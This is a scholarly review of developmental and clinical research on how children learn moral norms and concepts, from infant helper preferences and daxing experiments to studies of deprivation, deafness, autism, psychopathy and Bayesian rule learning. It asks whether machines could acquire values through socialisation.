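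Michael Tomasello gives participation a larger role, because he thinks morality starts in shared activity. His account of children's morality draws on Darwall's idea of claims that people make on one another. When two people commit to doing something together, each becomes answerable to the other for doing their share. Young children first understand such obligations between partners, and from about age three they extend them to the group, as norms about how "we" do things.

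A 2009 study by Maria Gräfenhain and colleagues gives this some support. An adult either agreed with a child to play a game together or joined the child's game without an agreement, then suddenly stopped playing. The 24 three-year-olds tried to bring the adult back, or waited for her to resume, more often if there had been an agreement. The 24 two-year-olds showed no such difference. The three-year-olds' response is close to an early understanding of promising, since the adult stopped playing in both cases but broke an agreement in only one.

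Norms that bind a whole group are harder to study in children too young to interview. Toddlers copy adults all the time, but a child who copies may think only that people act this way, not that they *ought* to. In *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) looked for better evidence in children's protests when someone else breaks a rule.

Researchers tested 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds from German daycare centres. In one game, an experimenter showed the child two ways of getting a block into a gutter at the end of a board: pushing it with a bat, or tilting the board so that it slid. In one condition, she called pushing "daxing" and treated tilting as a mistake. In the other, she presented both as equally good options. A puppet named Max then arrived and said either that he was going to dax, in the first condition, or only that he was going to show the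 child something, in the second. In both conditions he tilted the board.

In a study by Rakoczy and colleagues, three-year-olds objected in plainly normative words, such as "It does not go like this!", more often when tilting was a mistake than when they saw the same movement in the control condition. Two-year-olds rarely used such language. But when the researchers also counted orders such as "Take the stick!", the children protested more at the mistake than at the control movement, with no reliable difference between the ages.

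In a second study, another 24 three-year-olds learned a different version of daxing, played with building blocks, and this time all of them learned the rules. Max always built with the blocks, but the children protested much more when he had said he wanted to dax than when he had said he would rather build. They seem to have understood that the rule applied to him only once he had joined the game, as one would expect from Searle's formula "X counts as Y in context C". A review by Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) concludes that children of two to three treat rules like these as binding on anyone who plays, not just on themselves.

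Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, question how much protests can reveal about a child's understanding of norms. For example, the puppet Max says he will do one thing and then does another, so a child might be objecting to the mismatch and not to a broken rule. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* makes the more basic objection that rules that define a game aren't social norms, since playing daxing wrongly doesn't hurt anyone or let anyone down. According to this critique, children's sense of norms begins in the first year as a practical skill, which they develop through emotional engagement, wordless agreement and conversation with the people around them. If so, this sense depends on participation even more than Tomasello thinks, but puppet experiments are a poor way to test that.

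### A norm from a single action

In the daxing study, an adult told the children which action was correct. Schmidt and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, found that three-year-olds infer norms even without such instruction. The children saw an adult perform an action, and nothing in the adult's words or manner suggested that this was the right way to do it. They still stepped in to enforce the norm when others "broke" it. Schmidt and colleagues call children of this age "promiscuous normativists" because they so readily infer what everyone ought to do from what someone does.

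Children may be ready for this even earlier. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2019), in *Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Correct Non-Conforming Actions by Others*, taught toddlers a simple game-like action and found that they corrected people who did it differently. At eighteen months, a correction may mean only "that's not how we do it", without any idea of a rule that applies to people in general. Younger children seem to notice what particular people, such as their parents, expect of them. A more impersonal view of rules appears at around three. Schmidt and Tomasello, in *Young Children Enforce Social Norms*, attribute the enforcement to children's identification with their group, because a child gains nothing personally from correcting a stranger's game.

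The single-action experiment is evidence against one version of the participation reading, because the children learned a particular norm by watching, without first being corrected. However, they already had three years of social life, which may have taught them that people's actions often follow norms. The finding also suggests that participation could help in a different way, by leading children to discard mistaken norms. A child who infers norms so readily will infer many that do not exist. Being ignored, laughed at or contradicted by other children would correct these mistakes quickly. Watching would correct them more slowly, since the child would have to wait for somebody to break the supposed norm without anyone minding.

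The bargaining between equals that Piaget described also appears in this research, but at younger ages than he expected. Butler (2015) cites experiments in which young children invented new norms together when they needed them, and negotiated when they had learned conflicting ones. The children could not have learned the invented norms by observation, because those norms did not exist yet. But a person can understand a norm without having helped to make one, just as someone who has never helped to draft a law can know what a law is.

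### Learning about people and learning from them

Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, thinks that most of this research fails to distinguish two ways other people can help a learner, who may learn *about* them or *from* them. She uses "cognitive gadget" to mean a mental skill that people build during childhood from older, inherited parts, using a design that comes from their culture and not their genes. Reading is a clear example. In *Is morality a gadget?*, Heyes (2019) asks whether morality is another, and concludes that nobody yet knows, partly because researchers have not separated these two kinds of learning.

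Children learn to recognise faces by seeing many of them. The people they see need no skill at recognising faces, so children learn about them rather than from them. But children learn to read aloud from someone who already can, because they have to hear words while looking at them in print, and only a reader can supply that pairing.

Moral learning could involve learning about other people or learning from them. Heyes gives the example of Hindu children who learn to bow to their elders. A child might watch adults bowing, guess that people bow to anyone bigger, then revise the guess after seeing a tall man bow to a short one. That child is learning mostly about people, and could succeed even if the adults bowed from habit or to get what they wanted. Another child might try bowing to a large playmate and notice that the adults look pleased or annoyed. If they react this way because they accept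 the norm, the child is learning it from them, even if they don't intend to teach it. Heyes describes the norm as leaking out through their emotional reactions.

The difference between these two kinds of learning also helps sort the other theories. A child learns about Turiel's crying victim, since even a toddler with no moral concepts cries when someone hits him, but learns from the experimenter who explains daxing. Learning from someone doesn't require participation, because a person can read a book with no chance to reply. Learning about people can involve participation, as when someone lives with them in a crowded flat. Leaked approval does require participation of a sort, since the adults are reacting to what the child did.

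Adults' approval, even when they show it unintentionally, can also influence a child who understands little about it. Some psychologists think that a girl whose father praises her for sharing toys will stop sharing once he leaves, unless she interprets his praise as a message about what is right. Heyes doubts this, because rats and pigeons often keep doing what earned them rewards long after the rewards stop, especially if the rewards came only occasionally. The girl may come to enjoy her playmates' delight because it used to accompany her father's praise, and this may keep her sharing reliably for years. Heyes grants that this is not the same as learning a general norm of sharing.

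### Moral grammar and the poverty of the stimulus

John Mikhail, a philosopher and legal scholar, compares moral knowledge to grammar. The linguist Noam Chomsky had argued that children must be born with some knowledge of language, because they master rules that nobody teaches them and few adults can state. Mikhail sees something similar in people's reactions to trolley problems. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. Most people accept turning the trolley and condemn pushing the man, though many cannot say why. Mikhail thinks they unconsciously apply principles like those of criminal law, which distinguish harm as a means to an end from harm as a side effect. He adds that children of three or four already judge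 two acts with the same result differently if the intentions differ.

The reasoning from such facts to innate knowledge is called the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, and it goes roughly like this.

1. Young children's moral judgements follow fairly intricate principles, for example about intention.
2. The examples, corrections and explanations that children receive fit many other principles equally well.
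3. Learners with no prior leanings would therefore settle on different principles, and many would get them wrong.
4. Children mostly settle on the same ones.
5. So children bring some moral knowledge, or at least a leaning towards certain principles, to the task.

The second step resembles the problem of Wittgenstein's pupil, whose correct answers up to 1000 fitted more than one rule. But the nativist is making a claim about how much evidence children actually receive, which researchers could check. Heyes complains that hardly any have. One group of researchers set aside explicit moral instruction as rare based on a single study of two children.

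Where researchers have looked, they have found that other people give children a lot of evidence about morality. In the preschools Nucci and Turiel observed, victims immediately showed offenders that some acts hurt. Parents also convey more than they realise. In a 2015 study that Heyes describes, Lisa Chalik and Marjorie Rhodes recorded parents and their four-year-olds talking about a picture book. The parents said equally often that one should help members of the child's own group and members of another group, but they mentioned fairness more often when explaining why to help the child's own group. Such hints may be one reason four-year-olds tend to express a stronger obligation towards their own group.

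Ordinary talk also gives children plenty of evidence about intention. Whenever a parent accepts or rejects "it was an accident" as an excuse, the child can learn about the difference between harming someone and meaning to. Children could perhaps infer moral rules from this evidence through general-purpose learning, which some researchers describe with Bayesian models that compare how well possible rules fit the evidence. The principle about means and side effects is harder for opponents of nativism to explain, because parents seldom discuss it. But the best evidence that people follow it comes from adults and older children, who have had many years to learn it.

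Heyes proposes a stricter test. To show that a moral ability is innate, a nativist should show that it varies with particular genes, that it does not vary with experience, and that a child's surroundings contain too little information for the child to learn it. No moral ability has passed this test. That does not make nativism false, and Heyes warns that a bias against nativism would be as harmful as the bias towards it that she sees in moral psychology.

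Even if nativism is true, children would still need social interaction. A baby born ready to learn a language will not learn one if nobody speaks or signs to it, and a child born with a moral grammar would still have to learn a lot about people to use it. But nativism would strengthen Bostrom's doubt that engineers could copy the way humans acquire values, because a machine without a moral grammar could go through the same childhood as a person and acquire different concepts.

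### Do babies prefer helpers?

Nativists have also looked for moral evaluation in children who have had little time to learn. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants of six and ten months a wooden circle with googly eyes that tried to climb a hill and slid back. Sometimes a second shape pushed the climber up, and sometimes a third pushed it down. When an experimenter then offered the infants the two pushing shapes, all 12 of the six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. Bloom and Hamlin took such results as signs of an early moral core on which later learning builds.

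Five years later Damian Scarf and colleagues noticed that the climber bounced up and down after the helper pushed it to the top, whereas the hinderer's arrival involved an unpleasant-looking collision. Infants might have preferred the helper because they liked the bouncing. Hamlin and colleagues disputed this explanation, but other laboratories had trouble reproducing the effect at all. Heyes cites a review in which only 37% of experiments by outside researchers had found it.

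ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories, then ran a much larger test. Its report, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, covers 567 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, from 37 laboratories. About 49% of those who saw the social version of the hill scene chose the helper, as expected if they were choosing at random. The report concludes that the preference is weaker than researchers had thought, appears later, or does not exist. Because of the sample size, this result should count for much more than that of the original experiment, which had 28 infants.

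This does not discredit the whole literature, because the hill is only one of several scenes researchers use. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) cite estimates pooled from many experiments, including the failures, that still show an overall preference for helpful characters. They also ran a new test over video calls, in which a toy bear dropped its ball and one rabbit returned it while another ran off with it. Of 24 eleven-month-olds, 22 then looked longer at the helpful rabbit. Oddly, Hamlin has had more difficulty repeating the classic findings in the laboratory than online. An interview in *Episode 32* of the podcast It's Innate discusses this problem.

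The preference was also fragile when characters behaved inconsistently, as all real people sometimes do. When a rabbit helped four times and then took the ball once, or did the reverse, 48 infants showed a preference for the more helpful character on one of the planned analyses but not on others. They did not look reliably longer at the change in behaviour. When the odd action came first, infants showed no preference. Woo and colleagues conclude that infants struggle to evaluate anyone who is even slightly inconsistent.

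Babies can learn a good deal in eleven months, so Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025) tested five-day-old babies in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*. The newborns saw two looping animations side by side, each with a pair of plain grey balls. Both balls moved by themselves in the social versions, but in the control versions one ball was inert, so the other was only moving towards or pushing an object. Eighteen newborns saw each version.

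| Experiment | What the balls did | Seconds looking at approach or helping | Seconds looking at avoidance or hindering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, social | One ball approached or avoided another | 44.5 | 25.1 |
| 1, control | The same movements towards or away from an inert ball | 30.6 | 30.8 |
| 2, social | One ball pushed a struggling climber up or down | 45.6 | 30.1 |
| 2, control | One ball pushed an inert ball up or down | 31.6 | 37.5 |
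| 3, social | Repeat of the social version of Experiment 2 | 45.2 | 28.2 |

In each social version, 14 of the 18 newborns looked longer at the friendlier animation, and the third experiment was a preregistered replication. But the groups were small, and the third experiment had no control version because the lead researcher changed universities and lost access to newborns. In the second experiment, the preference appeared only in the first of two trials. It would be sensible to wait for other laboratories to replicate the findings, since the original hill result looked just as convincing.

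Geraci and colleagues think it very unlikely that five-day-olds have seen enough helping and hindering to learn the difference. That seems right about helping, but newborns may learn some relevant things very fast. Heyes cites a 1971 finding that newborns cry more at recordings of their own cries than at those of another newborn, which suggests that they associate crying with their own distress and are not responding to another's. Geraci and colleagues cite later studies in which newborns got more upset at another baby's cries than at their own, so the evidence conflicts on one of the simplest reactions that might count as empathy.

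### From liking helpers to judging character

Looking longer at a helper requires much less than thinking that the hinderer did something *wrong*. An infant may simply like one character better, as people like some tunes better than others. If this preference is a form of caring, it involves very little understanding. Infants would show better evidence of a moral concept if they used one kind of good or bad behaviour to predict another.

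*Infants make moral character inferences in multi-agent social interactions* (Zeng, Gill and Sommerville, 2026) reports an experiment with 160 infants aged 12 to 24 months. The infants watched an animated shape chase and hit another until a third stepped in to protect the victim. Then one of the characters shared four strawberries between two newcomers, either equally or three to one. Infants tend to look longer at what they do not expect. When the protector shared, they looked longer at the unequal split (about 16 seconds, against 11 for the equal one). When the aggressor shared, they looked longer at the equal split (about 13 seconds against 9), as if they had expected the aggressor to be unfair. A second experiment with 96 infants replicated the result for protectors, but the infants showed no clear expectation about aggressors.

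*Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* supports a narrower interpretation of what infants understand. In its experiments, infants expected a helper to help again in a new situation only if the recipient was the same as before. They seem to have concluded that the helper cared about that individual, not that the helper was kind. This does not explain why the infants who watched the strawberries expected a protector to be fair to strangers, so the two sets of results are in some tension. But it does show how easily adults can mistake an infant's understanding of who likes whom for a judgement of character.

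Zeng and colleagues also asked parents about siblings and daycare. Infants with both siblings and daycare experience distinguished protectors from aggressors, while infants with neither did not, and age differences did not explain this. The result fits a socialisation account, but the analysis was exploratory, the two groups compared were small, and neither siblings nor daycare had a reliable effect on its own.

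### Why an ordinary childhood cannot settle the matter

The earliest abilities, such as attending to helpers and being upset by crying, least resemble moral concepts. By about three, children know that hitting is worse than breaking a custom, that a partner who agreed to play should not just stop, and that a rule applies to whoever joins the game. They must learn some of this from other people, since no child could work out alone that one daxes with a bat or bows to grandparents. But children can often learn such rules by watching a demonstration, without taking part. Participation is more likely to be necessary for understanding agreements and promises, because a child may have to be let down by a partner, or let one down, before seeing that an agreement binds. Gräfenhain's three-year-olds had probably had both experiences, as had almost every other child their age.

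It is hard to tell which experiences teach ordinary children moral concepts, because they watch people, play with equals, are scolded, hear explanations and get hurt in the same few years. Even having a sibling combines several of these experiences, since a child can see the sibling get hurt, bargain with them and fight with them over toys. If infants with siblings always did better, nobody could tell which of these experiences had helped. Siblings are also not assigned at random, so other differences between families could explain the result. A researcher could separate the effects of these experiences only by withholding some of them from a child, which would be unethical.

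Even discovering exactly which ingredient children rely on would not show that every learner needs it, because a learner who lacked it might manage in another way. Children who can hear, for example, learn to read by matching printed words to sounds they already know. Many people who were born deaf have also learned to read, often with great effort, but someone who had studied only hearing children might well conclude that learning to read requires hearing speech.

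## What happens when social contact, language or social skill is limited?

Some children have grown up with very little care or conversation, and people differ widely in how easily they can tell what others think and feel. If moral concepts depend on social interaction or social skill, people with much less of either should lack some of these concepts or understand them differently.

Social contact is how much a person deals with others, and social skill is how well they work out what others think and feel, and respond to it. Janhonen's claim that only a socially capable agent can grasp social concepts is about skill, while the proposal to socialise machines is about contact. Four groups help to separate the two.

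| Group | What is limited | What people in the group usually have |
|---|---|---|
| Children raised in severely depriving institutions | Personal care and attention from adults | Other children nearby and, after adoption, a family |
| Deaf children who learn sign language late | Conversation | Company, play, comfort and scolding |
| Autistic people | Ease in reading and responding to non-autistic people | Ordinary amounts of contact |
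| People with strong psychopathic traits | Guilt and concern for others | Contact and, in some cases, considerable social skill |

All of these people had some social contact growing up. If they have ordinary moral concepts, a learner might still need some contact, but perhaps less, or a different kind, than people tend to assume.

### Children who grew up in institutions

Children in Romanian orphanages in the 1980s had almost no ordinary social life. Staff gave them little or no personal care or stimulation. Food and hygiene were also very poor, as *Early severe institutional deprivation is associated with a persistent variant* reports, so later difficulties might come from malnutrition or illness as well as from neglect. Researchers can largely rule out that the children were there because of existing difficulties, because they entered very young and almost none left until the government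 fell in 1989, as *Do natural experiments have an important future* explains.

Families in the United Kingdom then adopted some of them, and the English and Romanian Adoptees study has followed 165. *The adult outcome of childhood quasi‐autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation* (Rodriguez‐Perez, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) describes them in their early twenties. Of 101 who had spent more than six months in institutions, 26 had shown autism-like features in childhood. These 26 still had social difficulties after years of family life, and 59% of them were unemployed, compared with 26% of the other 75 and 11% of a group with little or no deprivation. Early deprivation can evidently do lasting harm to social skill, though most of these children did not develop autism-like features. But the study measured symptoms, intelligence and daily functioning, which reveal little about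 moral concepts.

Janhonen relies on a smaller but more direct study of moral judgement. Escobar, Huepe and colleagues, in *Brain signatures of moral sensitivity in adolescents with early social deprivation* (2014), recorded the brain activity of 19 Chilean adolescents aged 11 to 15. All had experienced at least six months of early deprivation, mostly in institutions, before they were adopted. The researchers compared them with 18 adolescents who had grown up with their biological parents. Both groups saw scenes in which someone harmed a person or an object, and had to judge quickly whether the harm was deliberate.

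In the comparison group, activity at the front of the head was stronger when someone hurt a person deliberately than when they did so by accident. The adopted adolescents showed no such difference there. They also had less activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex that other research links to moral judgement. Janhonen takes this as a sign of how much a socially poor environment matters for moral development.

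Yet the adopted adolescents judged the scenes as accurately as the others did. Both groups found the task hard, with average accuracy of about 70% when someone hurt a person deliberately and 55% when it was an accident. The adopted adolescents also had no more behavioural problems on a standard checklist. They had lived with their adoptive families for about ten years on average, and the researchers had excluded anyone with serious cognitive difficulties. Little was known about their mothers' pregnancies, including whether the mothers drank alcohol. The study therefore suggests that a bad start followed by a fairly ordinary upbringing may change how the brain processes harm, but it gives no sign that a concept is missing.

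Baez, Herrera and colleagues (2018), in *Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents*, did find a difference in the judgements themselves. They compared 35 boys aged 12 to 19 from an institution in Cali, Colombia, with 22 boys from the same district who lived with their families. The boys read stories that varied in whether a character meant harm and whether the character caused it, then rated each act from 1 (totally forbidden) to 7 (totally permissible).

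The two groups did not differ reliably in how they judged deliberate harm, failed attempts to harm or harmless acts, but the boys from the institution judged accidents more harshly. They thought it worse to hurt someone by accident than to try to hurt someone and fail, while the other boys thought the opposite. The boys from the institution were also worse at telling what people were thinking or feeling from photographs of their eyes, scoring about 8 out of 17, compared with 10 for the other boys. Boys with lower scores on this test tended to condemn accidents more severely.

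These boys clearly have a concept of wrongdoing, but they give less weight than their peers to innocent intentions. Baez and colleagues compare this with the judgements of much younger children. However, the boys had entered the institution at about ten and a half on average, after extreme poverty, neglect or abuse, so most had had a family life in infancy. They also did worse on tests of executive function, which includes holding information in mind and restraining a first response, although this did not fully explain their harsher judgements. Another possibility is that a boy whom adults have often hurt learns to distrust the excuse that it was an accident. He would then judge harshly because of what he had learned from other people, rather than because he had learned too little from them.

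The Bucharest Early Intervention Project was the only one of these projects to assign children to different kinds of care at random. In 2001 it recruited 136 institutionalised children under 31 months old. Half went to foster families and half stayed in the usual care (*Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents*). *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* (Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues, 2023) reviews how this affected callous-unemotional traits, which include a lack of guilt and little concern for others. At age 12, children from the usual-care group were about seven times as likely to score above a cut-off for these traits. But the groups did not differ reliably across the full range of scores, so the result may depend on a few children with very high scores.

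This evidence is about whether children care, not whether they understand. A child who seems callous may also have cared once. Pasalich and colleagues describe a theory that some children cope with repeated trauma by switching off their emotions. These children may look indifferent because feeling anything has become too painful.

*Moral judgment in relation to behavioral and cognitive disorders in adolescents*, by Sigman, Ungerer and Russell, provides some support for the idea that taking part in social interaction matters. They studied 20 adolescents with emotional difficulties and cognitive delays. Those whose teachers described them as shy and submissive reasoned less well about moral issues than those who were assertive and socially engaged, and intelligence did not explain the difference. But shy teenagers may say less when an adult asks them about a moral problem, and so appear to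 understand less than they do.

### Deaf children who learn to sign late

Most deaf children have hearing parents, many of whom cannot sign when the child is born. Some of these children don't have full access to any language until they start school. They eat with their families, play with other children and get told off, but they miss most of the talk around them, including explanations of why someone is angry. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* points out that they don't usually have other developmental problems, which makes them especially useful to study.

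Deaf children with delayed language are late to develop reasoning about other people's beliefs. In a typical false-belief task, a puppet puts a toy in a box and leaves, someone moves the toy, and the child has to say where the puppet will look for it. Hearing children usually get this right by about five. Deaf children with delayed language often take years longer, even on versions that use hardly any words, so trouble understanding the question cannot be the only reason.

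Deafness itself does not seem to be the cause. Deaf children with good access to a sign language from the start generally reach the expected milestones, according to *Education and health of children with hearing loss*. *Training deaf college students to improve their theory of mind* reports that deaf people with deaf parents may eventually reason about minds as well as hearing people do, and suggests that those with hearing parents fall behind because they get less conversation at home.

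Brain scans fit this explanation. *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children with delayed exposure* reports on 33 children aged 4 to 12 who were fluent in American Sign Language, 12 of whom were first exposed to it up to seven years late. In those 12, a brain region that responds to stories about people's thoughts was less specialised than in native signers of the same age. It looked more like that of younger children who had used language for a similar length of time.

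Research in Nicaragua suggests that people can still get better at understanding false beliefs as adults. Deaf children there began creating a new sign language in the 1970s, after special schools brought them together. In 2009 Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported that adults from the first generation of signers, who had few signs for mental states, did worse on false-belief tasks than younger signers. Two years after the first tests, the adults had learned more of these signs and did better on the tasks.

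Not every study finds that early signing helps. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* discusses one in which deaf young adults did worse than hearing people on harder tasks, such as understanding sarcasm, regardless of when they had learned to sign. But the test was probably in writing, which may have put the deaf participants at a disadvantage.

Very little research has examined whether late signers make different moral judgements. The closest evidence concerns moral emotions in children aged one to five with cochlear implants, devices that give deaf people some access to sound. *Preliminary findings on associations between moral emotions and social behavior* reports that these children showed less shame or guilt than hearing children when experimenters staged a mishap with a toy, and less pride when they succeeded at a task. However, a child who shows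 little guilt may still know that breaking someone's toy is wrong.

Late signers probably recognise deliberate harm as wrong but are slower than other children to excuse accidents, because doing so requires working out what the other person believed or intended. Researchers could test this with picture stories.

In 1892 the psychologist William James published the recollections of Theophilus d'Estrella, a deaf man who remembered stealing money as a boy and coming to feel that it was wrong, before he had learned any formal language. Wittgenstein questioned how the writer of a similar memoir, which James had also quoted, could be sure he had correctly put his wordless thoughts into words. If d'Estrella remembered correctly, a child can acquire some idea of wrongdoing without discussing reasons in a shared language. But he had lived among people and communicated with them by gesture, so his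 story does not show that a child could do it alone.

### Autistic people and accidental harm

Autistic people communicate and interact differently from most people, and many find it hard to tell what non-autistic people are thinking. The autistic sociologist Damian Milton has argued that this difficulty goes both ways, since non-autistic people often misread autistic people. Autistic children usually live with parents and siblings and go to school, so studying them can test whether moral concepts require ordinary social skill, but not whether they require social contact.

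In 1996 the psychologist James Blair gave autistic children the moral/conventional task, which asks whether an act would still be wrong if no rule forbade it. The children distinguished moral from conventional offences, even those who failed false-belief tasks, which test the ability to infer what others think. This suggests that children can understand that hitting is wrong without being skilled at such inferences.

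In 2006, Alan Leslie, Ron Mallon and Jennifer DiCorcia tested whether autistic children judge acts wrong just because they dislike seeing someone cry. They added stories about a "cry baby", a child who gets upset for no good reason. Neither autistic children nor typically developing preschoolers condemned the person who had upset the cry baby. The autistic children therefore were not treating every act that leads to tears as wrong, even though many of them had great difficulty understanding false beliefs.

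Margoni and Surian (2016) are more cautious in *Mental State Understanding and Moral Judgment in Children with Autistic Spectrum Disorder*. They accept that basic moral judgement appears intact in autism, but suggest that autistic people may judge mainly by consequences. In most simple stories, someone both intends harm and causes it, so a child who considered only the result would still give the expected answer. Stories about accidents and failed attempts are a better test because the intention and the result conflict.

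Joseph Moran and colleagues used such stories with autistic adults in 2011. They did as well as non-autistic adults on a false-belief task, and made similar judgements of deliberate harm and failed attempts. But they were less forgiving of accidents, and did not reliably judge an accident to be less wrong than a failed attempt. The results from Cali were very similar, although the boys there were a very different group who had experienced neglect, poverty or abuse. Both groups seem to have the concept of wrongdoing, but seem to find it harder to apply to accidents or to apply it differently.

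*Disgust Processing and Potential Relationships with Behaviors in Autism* describes a study in which autistic adults judged other people's offences, such as a friend giving away an embarrassing secret, more strictly, whether the offence was deliberate or accidental. According to the same review, autistic people can often work out what others think as well as anyone if they have more time.

*Moral Foundations Theory Among Autistic and Neurotypical Children* reports that autistic and non-autistic children tend to reach similar verdicts but explain them differently. Autistic children more often repeat the story or give a short, concrete reason. This may mean they understand the verdict less fully, or it may reflect how they talk to researchers. A judgment that differs from the majority's is not necessarily a mistake, since a person who holds a careless friend responsible for revealing a secret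 may have thought about it as carefully as one who forgives her.

In "Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency" (2002), the philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued from the case of autism that a person can be a moral agent by caring about reasons and trying to act on them, much as Kant thought. Many followers of David Hume think instead that moral concern grows out of empathy, and people with psychopathic traits seem to support this view because they lack both. Kennett replied that autistic people also lack ordinary empathy, yet many are deeply conscientious. Some describe working out explicitly what they owe to people whose feelings they find hard to read.

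The claim about empathy is the weak point. Researchers now distinguish working out what someone feels from being moved by it. Many autistic people are strongly moved by another person's distress once they notice it, so their concern could still depend on empathy. The philosopher Victoria McGeer has suggested that it might also come from a strong desire for order and consistent rules, which is emotional too. Even so, Kennett's cases show that a person can become conscientious without easily picking up frowns, hints and tones of voice. This matters for Janhonen's proposal, which relies heavily on such signals.

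The evidence from autism therefore counts against the claim that grasping moral concepts requires ordinary social skill, at least for concepts of harm. It is weaker evidence about concepts such as rudeness, which depend on local expectations that people rarely state. It doesn't count against the claim that learners need social contact, because the autistic people in these studies had plenty of it.

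### Psychopathic traits and the moral/conventional task

Psychopathic traits include deceitfulness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt and empathy. People have these traits to different degrees, and some who score highly are charming and skilled at manipulation, though many are not. If those who are socially skilled do not understand moral concepts, then social contact and skill together are not enough to acquire such concepts.

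Blair seemed to have found such a failure in 1995, when he gave the moral/conventional task to ten patients with psychopathy and ten without. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* notes that his participants were psychiatric hospital patients legally classed as having a psychopathic disorder. Those with psychopathy did not reliably distinguish moral from conventional offences. According to *Psychopaths and blame*, they tended to say that no offence would be acceptable, whoever permitted it. A common explanation is that they do not empathise with victims, so they do not see suffering as a reason against harming people that applies whatever the rules are.

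Oddly, though, these patients erred by being too strict, treating breaches of convention as seriously as moral offences. A person who saw nothing special about harm might be expected to say instead that hitting is fine if the teacher allows it. Blair suggested that the patients were trying to show that their treatment had worked, since they presumably wanted to be released. If so, their answers reveal little about their concepts.

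Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl addressed this problem in a 2012 study of 109 prisoners. They told participants how many of the listed acts people generally considered wrong even without a rule against them, and asked them to pick out which ones, so calling everything wrong was no longer a good way to make an impression. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but intelligence and some groups of psychopathic traits did. Aharoni and his colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that people with psychopathy cannot know what is morally wrong. This result should count for more than Blair's because the sample was much larger and the task gave participants less reason to pretend.

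Several later studies suggest that psychopathic traits affect what people would do more than what they judge to be right. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students said whether acts in moral dilemmas were acceptable and whether they would do them. Students with stronger psychopathic traits were more willing to do harmful things for a greater benefit, but did not find them more acceptable. *Rational, emotional, or both?* found no meaningful link between criminal offenders' total psychopathy scores and their moral decisions, though separate groups of traits predicted different decisions.

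People with stronger psychopathic traits may still have some trouble understanding moral standards. *Beyond Trolleyology* discusses a study that asked some participants whether they personally found an action acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggested that people with stronger psychopathic traits differ from others in their own standards and, to some extent, in their beliefs about what society accepts.

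These findings threaten the idea, in step 6 of the argument for socialising machines, that socialisation gives a learner a sense of how much moral concepts matter. Many people with strong psychopathic traits seem to have learned what others consider wrong without coming to care much about it. Only the learning is a discovery, because a lack of concern is part of the definition of psychopathy. A defender of the argument can point out that many of these people suffered abuse or neglect, so their socialisation was not normal. Pasalich and colleagues distinguish them from others whose callousness is linked to inherited differences in how strongly they respond emotionally. This second group is harder for the defender to explain, because their upbringing may have been normal. They fit better with Bostrom's account, in which experience leads to caring only in a learner with suitable inborn dispositions.

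## Can moral concepts be inferred by watching, without taking part?

Children, late signers and autistic people all learn right from wrong while dealing with others, so studying them cannot show how much a learner could learn from watching alone. This limit applies even to studies of the three-year-olds who inferred a norm from a single action. Mathematical models of learning avoid the problem because the researcher decides what evidence the learner receives. In the simplest models, the learner sees what people do, hears which acts they condemn, and works out the rule.

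### Five scoldings and two possible rules

Suppose a learner watches a nursery where teachers scold children for breaking, tearing, staining or soaking other children's things. The teachers might be enforcing a narrow rule, "do not damage other children's things", or a wide one, "do not let other children's things be damaged". Only the wide rule forbids a child to stand by while rain soaks a friend's book. The narrow rule covers 4 kinds of case, and the wide rule covers 8, because a child can either cause each kind of damage or fail to prevent it.

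Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis h once the learner has seen some data D:

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / Σ P(D | h′) × P(h′)

Here P(h) is how probable the hypothesis seemed beforehand, and P(D | h), the likelihood, is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. The sum runs over every hypothesis the learner is considering.

The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks people learn many moral rules in roughly this way. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) borrows the "size principle" from research on word learning. If a hypothesis covers |h| kinds of case, and the examples are a random sample of those cases, then n examples that all fit it have the likelihood (1/|h|)ⁿ.

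After five scoldings, all for damage that a child caused, the likelihood is (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024, for the narrow rule and (1/8)⁵, or 1 in 32,768, for the wide rule. A learner who began with even odds should now favour the narrow rule by 32 to 1, although both rules fit all five scoldings. If the wide rule were true, it would be an odd coincidence that nobody got scolded for standing by. Joshua May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, compares this to guessing which die a friend is rolling. If twelve rolls all come up below 6, the die could have ten sides, but the rolls are about 460 times as likely with a six-sided one.

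The result also depends on the learner's initial beliefs. Someone who initially thought the wide rule ten times as probable as the narrow one would favour the narrow rule by only about 3 to 1 after the same five scoldings. A single scolding for standing by would rule out the narrow rule, however many examples had supported it.

The calculation also depends on why the learner sees these examples and not others. Toddlers break a lot of things and rarely have a chance to prevent damage. If teachers scold children only for what happens in front of them, then even if the teachers believed in the wide rule, all five scoldings might concern damage that a child caused. A learner who allowed for this would stay much closer to even odds. So the learner needs to know something about the teachers and the children, as well as the list of scoldings.

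### Do people learn rules this way?

The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) describes experiments in which Nichols and colleagues showed people violations of an unfamiliar rule. When every example involved someone causing an outcome, people didn't think the rule also forbade failing to prevent it. They extended the rule that far only when some examples showed someone failing to prevent the outcome.

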